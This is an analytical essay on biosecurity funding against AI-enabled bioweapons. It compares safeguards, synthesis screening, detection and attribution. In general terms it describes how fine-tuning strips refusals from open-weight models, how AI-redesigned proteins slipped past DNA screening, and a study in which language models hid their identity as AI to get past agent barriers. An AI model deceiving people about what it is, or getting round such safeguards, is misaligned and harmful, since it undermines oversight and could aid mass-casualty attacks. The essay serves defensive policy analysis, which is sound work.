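The essay concedes that $10,000 may be the wrong budget. Someone who can pay to build and weaponize a biological agent in a laboratory is unlikely to be deterred by a computing bill of that size. The amount a safeguard must cost to circumvent rises in proportion to the attacker's budget. Against an attacker with $100,000 to spend on computing, a safeguard would have to cost $270,000 to undo today on hardware progress alone, and $7.4 million at the combined rate. The second figure is almost three-quarters of what it cost to train Evo 2.

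At the combined rate, a safeguard would have to cost $74 million to defeat today to keep out an attacker with a $1 million budget for three years. That is more than it cost to train Evo 2. No safeguard on Evo 2 could last that long against this attacker, who could afford to train an equivalent model after 1.6 years. A larger model costs more to train, so a safeguard on it might keep the same attacker out for longer if defeating it cost nearly as much as training an equivalent model.

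Removing safeguards takes skill and motivation as well as money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive, although highly motivated attackers remain a concern. The essay predicts that the skill barrier will weaken, because AI companies are trying to build agents that can do machine-learning engineering. An attacker with such an agent would need little more than the money for computing.

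The cost model also treats each attacker as paying separately to remove the safeguard. But once somebody has published an unprotected copy, as happened with gpt-oss, everyone after that pays nothing. Whether the safeguard holds therefore depends on the budget of the richest person willing to publish, which makes the essay's case stronger than its arithmetic does.

A safeguard that didn't depend on the price of computing would avoid most of this problem. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes early proposals to encrypt a model's parameters, so that users could run or modify it only after authorised decryption. This would make the model less open, and nobody has yet demonstrated the approach on a model of frontier size.

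## What else could the money buy?

An attacker who strips every protection from a downloaded model still has to obtain genetic material, work on it unnoticed, and infect people faster than anyone can respond. Money can make each step harder. In August, Guerra's team at RAND (2026) published a strategy that lists nine measures in four lines of defence.

- **Information:** three measures, which include safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive AI systems.
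- **Materials:** one measure, wider screening of biological products and the customers who order them.
- **Misuse:** two measures, real-time monitoring of how people use AI models, and sharing of warning signs among companies, agencies and governments.
- **Response:** three measures, early warning, attribution and rapid outbreak response.

Open-weight safeguards are therefore only one part of one line of defence. The team planned for attacks at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. In a RAND podcast (2026), Guerra says such events aren't hard to imagine, because the 1918 influenza killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people. A funder more worried about smaller attacks could accept the same list but rank its items differently.

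Since nobody knows how much AI will help attackers, a funder should also ask whether a measure would still be worth having if AI added nothing. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a War on the Rocks essay by a researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering, argues that AI already helps moderately skilled people alter existing viruses but can't invent new ones from scratch. It concludes that defence should rest mainly on the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses, with a few additions specific to AI.

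### Limiting access to information

#### Closed models and managed access

Closed models already have filters and account checks, which mainly affect novices. These safeguards are far from reliable, since about nine in ten participants in Zhang and colleagues' study of novices reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

Closed models can also be vulnerable to fine-tuning. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning that cost less than $0.20 overcame the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service, as this one did, can still inspect the training data and cancel the job, which the developer of a downloaded model can't do.

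AI companies pay for their own filters, so grants have a limited role here. A grantmaker can add more by funding outside tests, which are more credible than a company's assurance that its own filters work. But if AI does not improve an attacker's chances, neither the filters nor the tests reduce the risk.

Managed access goes further by withholding some abilities from most users. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, Anthropic doesn't offer its most capable model's protein design and other research biology abilities for general use. The company had just announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. It warned that, without robust safety measures, the same kind of ability could help people develop biological weapons.

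In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra wants such programmes to define precisely who a legitimate user is and then give those people the most powerful tools. The definition is the difficult part, because a university email address shows where someone works but not what they intend, and a strict rule could shut out small laboratories and researchers in poorer countries. Managed access works best against outsiders with no credentials. A trained biologist with a respectable job would probably pass the checks, and a state could employ one.

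A narrower control would let people use a biological design program but keep AI agents out. This is attractive because agents can operate such programs for users who lack the skill. *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether developers could build such barriers into their software. The barriers were ineffective against current agents, largely because several leading language models concealed or misrepresented their identity as AI systems.

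That result weakens the case for any barrier that relies on users to identify themselves honestly. It is less of a problem for managed access, where a person proves their identity once and is then responsible for whatever agent they run. Even a barrier that recognised every agent wouldn't protect software that people can download and edit, because they could remove the barrier.

#### Biological data

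Controls on data would act earlier, by keeping the most dangerous information away from people who want to train or alter a biological model. Drug and biotechnology companies already keep much of their data private, so Guerra is more concerned about open data and tools from universities and research institutes. She told Axios that she wants large new collections of biological data to help cure diseases, with tiers of access so that the data easiest to misuse goes to legitimate scientists.

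Biosecurity researchers have proposed a five-level scheme along these lines. It would sort types of pathogen data by how much each is likely to contribute to an AI model's dangerous abilities, and set technical restrictions to match the risk.

Unlike tamper resistance, data controls don't weaken as computing gets cheaper. An attacker who needs unpublished laboratory measurements won't get them from a tenfold fall in the price of computing. Data controls are therefore one of the few options that avoid the problem central to the 2026 essay's argument.

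Data controls are limited because nobody can recall data that is already public. Wei and colleagues, for example, retrained Evo 2 on viral sequences that anyone can download. The controls would therefore mostly cover data that laboratories haven't yet produced, and it might take years for the difference between public and restricted data to matter. The controls would hinder a skilled group that lacks its own data, but not a state that can run the experiments itself. They would also slow some legitimate research, including work on vaccines.

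#### Rules for releasing open weights

Governments or developers could decide which models to release, instead of trying to protect a model after its release. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety, with developers publishing a capable model's weights only if they have credible evidence that they can manage the risks. There is no common standard for this decision, so one company can judge a type of model too dangerous to publish while another publishes something similar after hardly any testing.

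A release rule would mainly give trials more time to finish. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. At the short end, an open model could match a closed one before a laboratory trial like Active Site's had finished. A rule that made developers wait for the result before releasing a model would prevent that, but only for the developers it covered.

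Existing rules cover biological models poorly. Gomes explains that the European Union's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. At Maiwald and colleagues' prices, the estimated $10 million spent on training Evo 2 would pay for about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of that threshold. The EU's guidelines also describe a general-purpose model as one that can generate language, or images or video from text, whereas Evo 2 generates DNA.

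Gomes opposes restricting open weights for a different reason. He argues that, without a supervised alternative, limits would push people towards informal channels and foreign providers, where nobody can audit what they do. Only 30 countries have public cloud centres with AI processors, so many governments and organisations depend on open models to avoid relying on foreign suppliers. As evidence that people get around restrictions, he cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced AI chips between October 2024 and May 2025. He also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned AI tools.

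This is a good argument against a general ban but a weaker one against a rule for the few models with the most dangerous biological abilities. Most of the demand Gomes describes is for ordinary work, which less dangerous models could do. He also worries that restrictions would reduce oversight, though someone who downloads a model and runs it privately already has no oversight. He proposes building checks into AI chips to prove what they are running. These checks would cover private use, but he acknowledges problems with older chips, the scale of the system and civil liberties.

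Policy work on release rules is cheap compared with running laboratories. If it succeeded, it would reduce the threat from novices and some skilled groups, but it would do little about the threat from states and nothing about risks that don't involve AI.

### Limiting access to materials

Synthesis screening acts on the step where a digital design becomes physical genetic material. A typical check has five stages:

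1. A customer sends a DNA or RNA sequence to a provider.
2. Software compares the sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins.
3. If there is a close match, a specialist examines it and may ask what the material is for.
4. The provider checks the customer's identity and whether they have a plausible need for the order.
5. The provider fills the order, refuses it or reports it.

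Screening DNA orders can stop someone who copied a known sequence from a journal as well as someone who used an AI model, so it would be useful even if AI added nothing to the threat. It is already in use. It affects novices and groups that have to buy their DNA, but not states, which can make their own.

Comparison with a database is limited by what the database's compilers know about. In 2025 a team at Microsoft tested this limit with AI tools for designing proteins. A protein's function depends heavily on its shape, and different sequences can produce similar shapes, so a redesigned protein might work like the original without resembling it closely enough to trigger an alert. Nabi's *Biodefense blind spot* reports that the team found AI-designed versions of dangerous proteins could get past the systems DNA manufacturers use. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the team did this with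 open-source design tools and then fixed the problem.

The patch matters as much as the failure because a company that supplies screening software can send an improved version to every provider, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can't update copies people have already downloaded. The test is also better evidence of how well the screen works than of how dangerous the designs are, since a protein can lose its function when its sequence changes.

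The bioengineer Drew Endy isn't convinced the fix will be enough, according to The Washington Times. He and his colleagues ask whether it is easier to get a language model to design a new harmful function or to use AI to detect one that has never existed before, a question no single patch can settle. CSIS, a Washington think tank, judges in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* that fixed lists will be inadequate once people can easily design novel organisms. It considers that ability well beyond the most advanced AI systems available when the report was written, but possibly closer than it seems. It adds that efforts to expand the lists are at an early stage and could fall behind because data collection is slow and uneven.

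One response is to check how a sequence was made as well as what it resembles. *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) proposes that design software keep a log of each project for the DNA provider to check. Each entry would contain a digital fingerprint of the one before, so a change to any entry would show up in all the later ones. A signature from the user's hardware would help show where the log came from.

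Berke and colleagues say that these techniques are mature and that the larger obstacles are institutional. Nobody runs the shared system, the extra work would fall unevenly across laboratories, and few institutions have staff who could review the logs. They recommend sorting out governance before spending more on the technology, and suggest that groups of providers start with a voluntary trial.

A voluntary log would probably do more to clear honest customers than to catch dishonest ones. An attacker could use software that keeps no log and submit the sequence without one. A missing log would become suspicious only once most legitimate customers provided logs.

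For now, DNA providers that don't screen orders at all are a simpler problem than dangerous designs that appear on no screening list. The new US rules for ordering synthetic DNA, which drew tempered praise from biosecurity experts in autumn 2026, bear directly on this problem, but their effect will depend on enforcement and on what other countries do. RAND found that several of its nine measures lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone. Screening looks like a clear example, because a customer refused in one country can try a provider in another. Grants could pay for test orders that reveal which companies miss dangerous sequences, or for free screening software for small providers.

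### Preventing accidents

A pandemic could start by accident. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the research organisation GovAI, argues that work on AI and biology has concentrated on deliberate misuse and given too little attention to biosafety, the prevention of accidents and errors. Laboratory accidents are frequent, though most have minor consequences, and they have happened in illicit weapons programmes as well as ordinary research. AI may lead to more accidents by increasing both the amount of advanced biological work and the number of people who attempt it. GovAI is particularly concerned about hobbyists, new entrants and under-resourced laboratories that handle dangerous material without proper safety systems.

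It recommends four measures to start with. Developers would require a biosafety certificate or similar assurance before giving someone access to an AI model with high-risk biological abilities. A central registry would collect accidents and near misses to which AI contributed. Insurers, grantmakers and investors would consider a laboratory's safety standards before insuring or funding it. Self-driving laboratories, where software chooses experiments and machines carry them out, would have standards for physical containment and for when to stop and ask a person.

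The third of these costs a funder almost nothing, because grantmakers already set conditions for their grants. Biosafety measures also make some deliberate misuse easier to notice, since work outside the usual procedures stands out more when most laboratories follow them. These measures don't stop a careful attacker who avoids such laboratories, and GovAI presents them as a foundation for targeted security measures, not a replacement. Preventing ordinary accidents would justify much of this spending even if AI had no effect on biological risk.

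### Detecting misuse before an attack

An attacker who gets past one barrier may leave traces at several. They might ask different AI models about a pathogen, contact more than one DNA provider, and buy equipment from separate suppliers. Each company would see something ambiguous, and no single organisation can see the whole pattern, so RAND wants shared infrastructure where companies and governments can combine these signs.

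A simple calculation shows the appeal and the drawback of this idea. Suppose there are 10 million honest users and three independent warning signs, each of which appears for 1% of honest users and 50% of attackers. The number of signs required to trigger an investigation determines how many honest users and what share of attackers are investigated.

| Signs needed for an investigation | Honest users flagged | Attackers flagged |
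|---|---|---|
| At least one | 297,000 | 87.5% |
| At least two | 2,980 | 50% |
| All three | 10 | 12.5% |

If investigators acted on a single sign, they would have to look into almost 300,000 innocent people. Requiring two signs would reduce that number by about 99% and still flag half of the attackers. No company could apply the two-sign rule alone if the signs appeared at different companies.

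In practice, however, these signs aren't independent. An honest virologist asks about viruses, orders viral DNA and buys laboratory equipment for good reasons, so many of the false alarms would involve the people whose work is most important to biodefence. Investigators would have to know enough biology to distinguish legitimate research from a threat, and the system would need legal limits on what companies can share about their customers.

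Individual AI companies already monitor their own models. War on the Rocks reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. The disclosure shows that monitoring can find suspicious requests, but not how many of these users meant to cause harm or how many others Anthropic missed.

Monitoring AI models can't detect someone who runs an open-weight model privately. A shared system could still detect that person's orders for DNA and equipment, which is a reason to include suppliers as well as AI companies. The system would affect novices and careless groups most, and a state with its own models and suppliers could avoid most of it. If AI added no risk, monitoring AI models would be wasted, but pooled information about orders would still be useful.

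### Finding an outbreak sooner

If prevention fails, the outcome depends on how early someone notices. Defenders seem to start at a disadvantage. According to *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, which summarises a 2025 RAND report by Casey Aveggio and colleagues, four of the five main asymmetries in biology favour the attacker, and the fifth barely favours the defender.

Most disease surveillance starts with patients, when doctors notice an unusual illness or a laboratory gets a positive test for a known pathogen. In sequencing, a machine reads the genetic material in samples of wastewater or in swabs from volunteers or travellers, and software looks for anything dangerous or unfamiliar. Sequencing can therefore find a new virus before anyone has designed a test for it.

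SecureBio's system is the best-documented example of what the money could buy. Its $17.2 million grant is meant to cut the wait for results from fourteen days to three. Saving those eleven days matters more when a disease spreads faster. If infections double every T days, they multiply by 2^(11/T) in that time.

A funder could instead pay for greater sensitivity, for example by reading more genetic material from each sample. A system that can detect an outbreak at one-tenth the size detects it about 3.3 doublings earlier (log₂ 10).

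| Time for infections to double | How much smaller the outbreak is with results 11 days sooner | Days gained from ten times the sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 12.7 times | 10 |
| 5 days | 4.6 times | 17 |
| 10 days | 2.1 times | 33 |

Faster results are worth most against a disease that spreads quickly, while greater sensitivity saves more days against a slow one. Reading ten times as much genetic material would also multiply the cost of consumables, which already limits how many samples SecureBio processes. For fast outbreaks, spending on faster results seems better than spending on greater sensitivity.

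Another essay in War on the Rocks warns that attackers can now design threats to evade surveillance systems built for natural pathogens. The warning applies most to tests for a particular known sequence. A system that reads everything in a sample should be harder to evade, though its software still has to recognise that an unfamiliar sequence is dangerous.

Early detection helps against natural outbreaks and every kind of attacker, so its value doesn't depend on AI. But a warning protects people only if someone acts on it. SecureBio's system could produce a result in three days and still do little good if a health agency then took two weeks to decide what it meant.

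### Protecting people during an outbreak

Respirators and air filters stop particles whether the virus inside them is natural, altered or completely new, so someone designing a virus can't easily get around them by changing its genome. Zaremba's preference for measures that work regardless of the pathogen therefore makes sense.

The protection a population needs depends on the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person would infect without it. An outbreak shrinks if that average falls below 1, so the measures together have to prevent more than 1 − 1/R of infections. That is more than half when R is 2, two-thirds when R is 3, and five-sixths when R is 6.

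Partial measures can together bring R below 1. Suppose R is 3, and cleaner air and respirators each prevent 40% of the infections that would otherwise occur. R falls to 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.08, so the outbreak still grows, but slowly. A small further measure, such as asking people with symptoms to stay at home, could then make it shrink.

Stockpiling respirators for critical workers has the more modest purpose of keeping hospitals, electricity, water and food supplies running while the disease spreads. Reusable respirators for a million workers would cost $30 million, assuming a price of $30 each and excluding storage, distribution and training. That is less than twice SecureBio's detection grant. A funder could buy such a stockpile fairly soon, but it would do little good if workers couldn't get the respirators in time or didn't wear them properly.

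Cleaner indoor air takes longer, because it means changing a large number of buildings. Owners can improve ventilation, add filters, or install ultraviolet lamps that inactivate airborne microbes. The equipment would protect people without any effort on their part, and it would reduce ordinary respiratory infections every winter even if no attack ever happened. Philanthropy can't pay to refit every building, so grants for safety research and building standards probably achieve more than grants for equipment. Neither respirators nor clean air would do much against a disease that spreads mainly by a route other than air, such as food or insects.

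Vaccines and treatments can end a pandemic, but they take months to develop. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. CEPI, an international vaccine coalition, wants to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat, which would be more than seven months faster than for COVID-19. Early detection lets this work start sooner, and respirators and clean air limit the damage until vaccines and treatments are ready.

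Researchers can prepare for whole families of viruses, but a stockpiled drug or vaccine works only against the pathogens it matches. The second War on the Rocks essay warns that attackers could design a pathogen to defeat stockpiled treatments. This is a good reason to pay for factories and methods that can switch quickly to a new product, as well as for stocks of existing ones. Known viruses still deserve attention because they will keep causing natural outbreaks with or without AI.

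### Making an attack less attractive

Attribution and preparedness can also prevent attacks by changing what an attacker expects to happen. According to a workshop summary from CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, attribution matters because planners expect biological attacks to be carried out secretly, and a government can't retaliate unless it knows whom to blame.

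A simple model shows how the parts fit together. An attacker who weighs costs and benefits will go ahead if

s × G > p × L

where s is the chance that the attack succeeds, G is what the attacker gains from success, p is the chance that someone identifies the attacker, and L is the loss from retaliation or punishment. Attribution raises p. Early detection and vaccines lower s, or reduce G by limiting the damage.

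Suppose G is 10 and L is 30, in the same units. With s at 50% and p at 10%, the attacker expects to gain 5 and lose 3, so the attack looks worthwhile. Doubling p to 20% raises the expected loss to 6, which should deter the attacker. If p stays at 10%, better preparedness that cuts s to 25% should also work, because the expected gain falls to 2.5. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* takes its name from this second approach.

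In the model, L is close to zero for someone who expects to die in the attack or wants the credit for it, because they have little to lose from being identified. Only a lower chance of success might change their mind. Attribution is therefore most useful against states and organised groups that have something to protect. Even they won't be deterred unless they know about a government's ability to trace pathogens, and believe in it, before they attack.

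To trace a biological attack to its source, investigators can compare the pathogen's genome with known strains, look for signs of engineering, and combine the results with ordinary intelligence work. In the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense wants the United States to invest in AI tools for this microbial forensics, along with surveillance and medical countermeasures. A wrong attribution might lead a government to punish an uninvolved country.

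CGSR considers the technologies for a strong deterrent and defence largely available, but no system connects them. Much of the remaining work is therefore coordination between agencies. Governments have to do that themselves, but outside funders can pay for exercises, planning and independent research.

### How the options compare

Many of these measures are still plans. RAND's *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* describes a workshop in May 2026 where 15 experts were working out what resources each measure would need, who would run it and how to tell whether it worked. RAND also warns that some safeguards will take years to build and test. The timings below are rough judgements based on what already exists.

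| Option | Attackers it affects | Useful if AI adds nothing? | How soon it could operate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on closed models | Mainly novices | No | Now | Attackers can switch to an open model |
| Managed access to AI models | People without credentials | No | Now, for some models | Insiders qualify; open models may offer the same abilities |
| Controls on biological data | Skilled groups without their own data | Very little | Years, mostly for new data | Nobody can recall public data |
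| Release rules for open weights | Novices and some skilled groups | No | Years, for a common standard | Developers elsewhere can publish similar models |
| Synthesis screening | Novices and groups that buy DNA | Yes | Now, with gaps | Some providers don't screen; lists miss new designs |
| Biosafety measures | Careless groups; also prevents accidents | Yes | Now for ordinary rules, later for AI-specific ones | A careful attacker can avoid them |
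| Shared monitoring for misuse | Novices and careless groups | Partly, through orders for materials | Years | False alarms; private use of open models is invisible |
| Early outbreak detection | All | Yes | Now, on a small scale | Needs a fast response |
| Protective equipment | All, if the disease is airborne | Yes | Soon, for critical workers | People must receive it and wear it properly |
| Cleaner indoor air | All, if the disease is airborne | Yes | Years | Requires changes to many buildings |
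| Vaccines and treatments | All | Yes | Now for known threats, months for new ones | May arrive late or not match the pathogen |
| Attribution | States and groups that fear punishment | Yes | Partly now, years for a connected system | Doesn't deter people with nothing to lose |

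## How can progress be measured?

Funders of these measures will later want to know whether their money reduced the risk. They could learn almost nothing from counting attacks, because catastrophic biological attacks are so rare.

Suppose a set of safeguards halves the chance of a catastrophic attack, from 0.2% a year to 0.1%. The chance of a decade without such an attack is 99% with the safeguards and 98% without them. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that the safeguards worked or did nothing should be 50.25% confident that they worked after a decade with no attack. It would take about 1,100 years without an attack for the evidence to favour the safeguards by three to one.

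Failed and abandoned plots would provide more information than completed attacks because there are probably more of them. But people who abandon a plot rarely say so, and a DNA company that refuses an order may never learn whether the customer was dangerous. Funders therefore rely on indirect measures of progress.

### From training steps to harm

The usual proxy for progress on open-weight safeguards is the number of fine-tuning steps a model withstands before its score on a biology test recovers. Using that number to judge whether a safeguard reduces the harm a funder wants to prevent requires four inferences, and none is fully supported.

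The first link runs from training steps to the test score. *TamperBench* showed that this score depends heavily on which attack the testers choose. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites studies in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed protections of this kind. Nobody knows the least training needed to undo a given safeguard, only the least that has worked in attacks tried so far.

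The second link is between the test score and what a person could do with the model. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that the tests AI companies report most often are public, and that models have quickly reached top scores on all of them. Even tests of practical laboratory skill leave out many real-world complications, so a high score is hard to interpret. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) call for tests based on the structure of the whole task, to show whether a model can guide someone through each element of success. Active Site's laboratory trial measured this link for novices using closed models, but nobody appears to have compared a protected open model with an altered copy in such a trial.

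The third link, from ability to the chance of an attack, depends on how many people want to attack and what other help they can get. It also includes routes to an attack that a biology test would miss. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models. The fourth link, from an attack to its harm, depends on the pathogen and on how fast others respond. Funders have forecasts for both links but no measurements.

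These gaps multiply. If each of the four links passes on between 10% and 100% of an improvement, the final reduction in harm is between 0.01% and 100% of what we would expect from the first number.

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* states that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) does not recommend a combination of safeguards, because researchers are still working out how to measure their resistance to new attacks.

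### Counting refusals

SecureBio's BioTIER test measures whether a model refuses dangerous biology questions and answers harmless ones (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, *BioTIER*, 2026). Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts, each of which had to pass three rounds of review. A model should refuse 398 of them for ordinary users, of which 249 concern the most dangerous topics and 149 concern research that could be misused but that verified scientists may need. The other 144 are harmless, though many are close to the boundary.

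The team ran each prompt ten times on each of 52 models. Three smaller language models judged whether each response contained the substance of what the user had asked for, and the majority verdict counted. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but refusal rates for the dangerous ones ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

It helps to measure responses to both dangerous and harmless prompts, because a model that refused everything would score 100% on the dangerous ones and be useless to a biologist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of the harmless prompts. But a model can refuse more dangerous prompts without becoming much less helpful on harmless ones. When the team tested Gemini 3.1 Pro again in July 2026, it refused 73.5% of the dangerous prompts, up from 45.5% in May, and its score on the harmless ones barely changed.

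The scores of two other closed models fell instead between May and July, from 67.2% to 52.3% for GPT-5.5 and from 80.2% to 68.0% for Grok 4.20. A grant report that quotes one score should therefore give the test date.

The best open-weight model, gpt-oss-120B, refused 47.1% of the dangerous prompts. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 88.9% for the company's open-weight model, Beam. But that figure averages several categories of harm and counts redirecting the user as a success, so a funder can't tell from it how Beam would do on BioTIER.

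BioTIER doesn't measure how accurate or useful an answer is. It also leaves out long conversations, other languages and deliberate attempts to get around a refusal. Marshall and colleagues call the results an upper limit on access to information, not a measure of uplift. Several AI companies, Sentinel Bio and Coefficient Giving helped fund the test's development but had no role in writing or running it.

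A more serious limit for open models is that the test uses the model as the developer released it. OpenAI had already shown that further training could bring gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe prompts close to zero. The model's 47.1% result helps predict what a casual user will get, but is of little use for predicting what someone with an altered copy will get.

In BioTIER, DeepSeek-V3.1 alone usually answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts, and a group of six models answered 388 between them. If a grant raised gpt-oss-120B's refusal rate from 47% to 95%, the grantee could report that refusals had doubled, but an attacker who tried several models would still get answers to almost every prompt. Funders should therefore track the number of prompts that every available model refuses, which was only 10. They should also check the quality of the answers, because an older model's answer may be wrong.

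SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that closed models lead open ones by only about four months. Active Site's trial took twice that long from its start to the release of its results.

### Checking how developers test their models

*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, RAND, 2026) argues that most existing testing methods suit closed models and miss risks that come with publishing the weights. It proposes four evaluation standards for open-weight models and uses them to assess developers' testing of 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four standards, and most met none.

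This is a useful baseline because anyone can repeat the review in a year and see whether the numbers have improved. It also covers developers whose models attackers could download, whereas most research on tamper resistance covers experimental models. But the standards concern testing, and a developer could test a model thoroughly, find that its safeguards fail, and publish it anyway. A family that meets none of the standards isn't necessarily dangerous either, since its models might be too weak to help anyone. A rise from one family to ten would show that developers had become more careful, but the effect on risk would be unknown.

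The count also treats all families equally. If 36 of the 37 met every standard and the most capable one met none, the score would be 97%, but attackers would use the one that met none.

### Testing the worst case

Before publishing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI's researchers made the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could, because they thought it was a mistake to test only the released version of an open model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes the test, which assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing, who could train the model much further but couldn't build an equivalent from scratch. The researchers removed the model's refusals, trained it on biology tasks and taught it to make better use of a web browser.

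Most studies of tamper resistance measure how much effort it takes to restore a blocked ability. OpenAI in effect fixed the effort and measured the ability, which is closer to the outcome a funder cares about: what an attacker ends up with.

One test consisted of written questions on five stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer. After extra training, it scored above the experts' baseline of roughly 20%. A developer who tested only the released model would not have learned what it could do.

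The altered model did worse on other tests. It remained below the expert baseline at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On SecureBio's tests, it averaged about 3 to 5 points higher than the open model DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

OpenAI's threshold for concern, "High", is the point at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that an altered version of gpt-oss did not reach this threshold. OpenAI also found that another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most tests, so publishing gpt-oss would add little to the existing danger.

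That comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because the researchers didn't give the other open models the same extra training. But a determined attacker might get further than they did, because their training sets were fairly small, their tools were simple, and they didn't train the model on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the result, and SecureBio's involvement only partly makes up for that.

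The OpenAI paper itself points out a further problem with judging each model against what is already available. If ten developers in turn each publish a model that scores 3 points higher than the last, each can truthfully call its contribution small, but together they will have raised the best available score by 30 points. A release test therefore needs a fixed limit as well as a comparison with rival models.

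### Measures for other interventions

Other kinds of biosecurity work have proxies too, though some have fewer uncertain steps between the measurement and the harm.

| Intervention | Possible measure | What a good result leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight safeguards | Cost of restoring the blocked ability | Whether the test reflects real ability, whether attackers have another model, whether anyone tries |
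| Synthesis screening | Share of test orders that providers catch | Whether attackers would use other providers or less recognisable sequences |
| Early detection | Days between the first infections and a confirmed warning | Whether officials act on the warning |
| Countermeasures | Days between identifying a pathogen and delivering a product people can use | Whether the product works well enough and people accept it |

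Measures of detection and countermeasures are closest to the outcome, since both start after an outbreak has begun and don't require guessing who would attack or why. Natural outbreaks also test them. Each winter, researchers can compare when a sequencing system first detected a new influenza strain with when hospitals noticed it. Open-weight safeguards have no comparable test, because no natural event shows how a would-be attacker behaves when a model can't help.

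A funder has to choose the right delay to measure. SecureBio plans to cut the time between taking a sample and getting a result from fourteen days to three. But if the system samples too few people to detect an outbreak before its sixth week, the warning still can't come before then.

Test orders can partly measure progress in DNA synthesis screening. They check the barrier an attacker would face, but an average can hide the weakest provider. If 19 of 20 companies catch every test order and one catches none, the average is 95%, yet an attacker needs to find only the one that fails. Small samples add uncertainty. Catching 95 of 100 randomly chosen orders is consistent with a true rate of about 89% to 98%.

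A measure close to the outcome makes a grant easier to judge, but doesn't make the work more valuable. Cleaner indoor air could prevent many deaths in a pandemic, yet its effect in a single building is hard to separate from everything else that affects how often people get sick.

Funders may be tempted to support whatever is easiest to measure. One BioTIER run needs 5,420 responses from a model and no laboratory, while Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and produced an uncertain answer. A funder who wants a number every quarter will find BioTIER much more convenient. We can't tell from current spending whether funders are giving in to this temptation, because detection, which receives much of the new money, is fairly easy to measure but also has good arguments in its favour.

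Simple measures of adoption carry the same risk. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) recorded "no tamper-resistant safeguards" for Google's Gemma models, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and xAI's Grok 1. This information is useful while such safeguards are absent. But if funders started to reward developers for having them, a developer could qualify with a safeguard that somebody can undo in minutes. To remain informative, the indicator would also need to report how much effort it takes to undo the safeguard.

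### A milestone that could fail

A grant milestone is a result that a research team promises to reach by a certain date. A team could meet even an ambitious-sounding milestone, such as "improve tamper resistance tenfold over existing methods", by choosing a weak method for comparison, a small model and an easy attack. The team would also be judging its own results. A milestone is more useful if the funder fixes those choices before the research begins and has someone outside the team run the test.

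For a screening grant, an outside team could send ten test orders to each of 20 named providers, and the grantee would miss the milestone if any provider filled more than one. A milestone for tamper resistance needs more detailed terms, as in the example below, which covers data filtering in a text model.

| Term | Agreed before the grant starts |
|---|---|
| Models | Two text models with 30 billion parameters, trained on 600 billion tokens each, one with filtered data and one without |
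| Tester | An outside team that the funder chooses and pays the same amount whatever the result |
| Attack budget | $27,000 of computing at prices on the day of signing, including failed attempts, and 12 weeks |
| Test | 1,000 new biology questions that the developers have not seen |
| Pass mark | No attempt restores more than a quarter of the gap between the two models |
| Ordinary usefulness | The filtered model scores within 2 points of the other on general knowledge |
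| Deadline | 31 December 2027, with no second attempt on a revised model |

The attack budget is the amount that, by the earlier calculation, a safeguard must withstand to keep out an attacker with $10,000 for three years if only hardware improves. At about $3.30 per exaFLOP, it would pay for fine-tuning on about 45 billion tokens, almost 150 times as many as in the longest attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models. Training each 30-billion-parameter model would cost about $360,000. No safeguard on a model of this size could meet the $740,000 requirement for faster progress, because an attacker could train an equivalent model for about half that amount.

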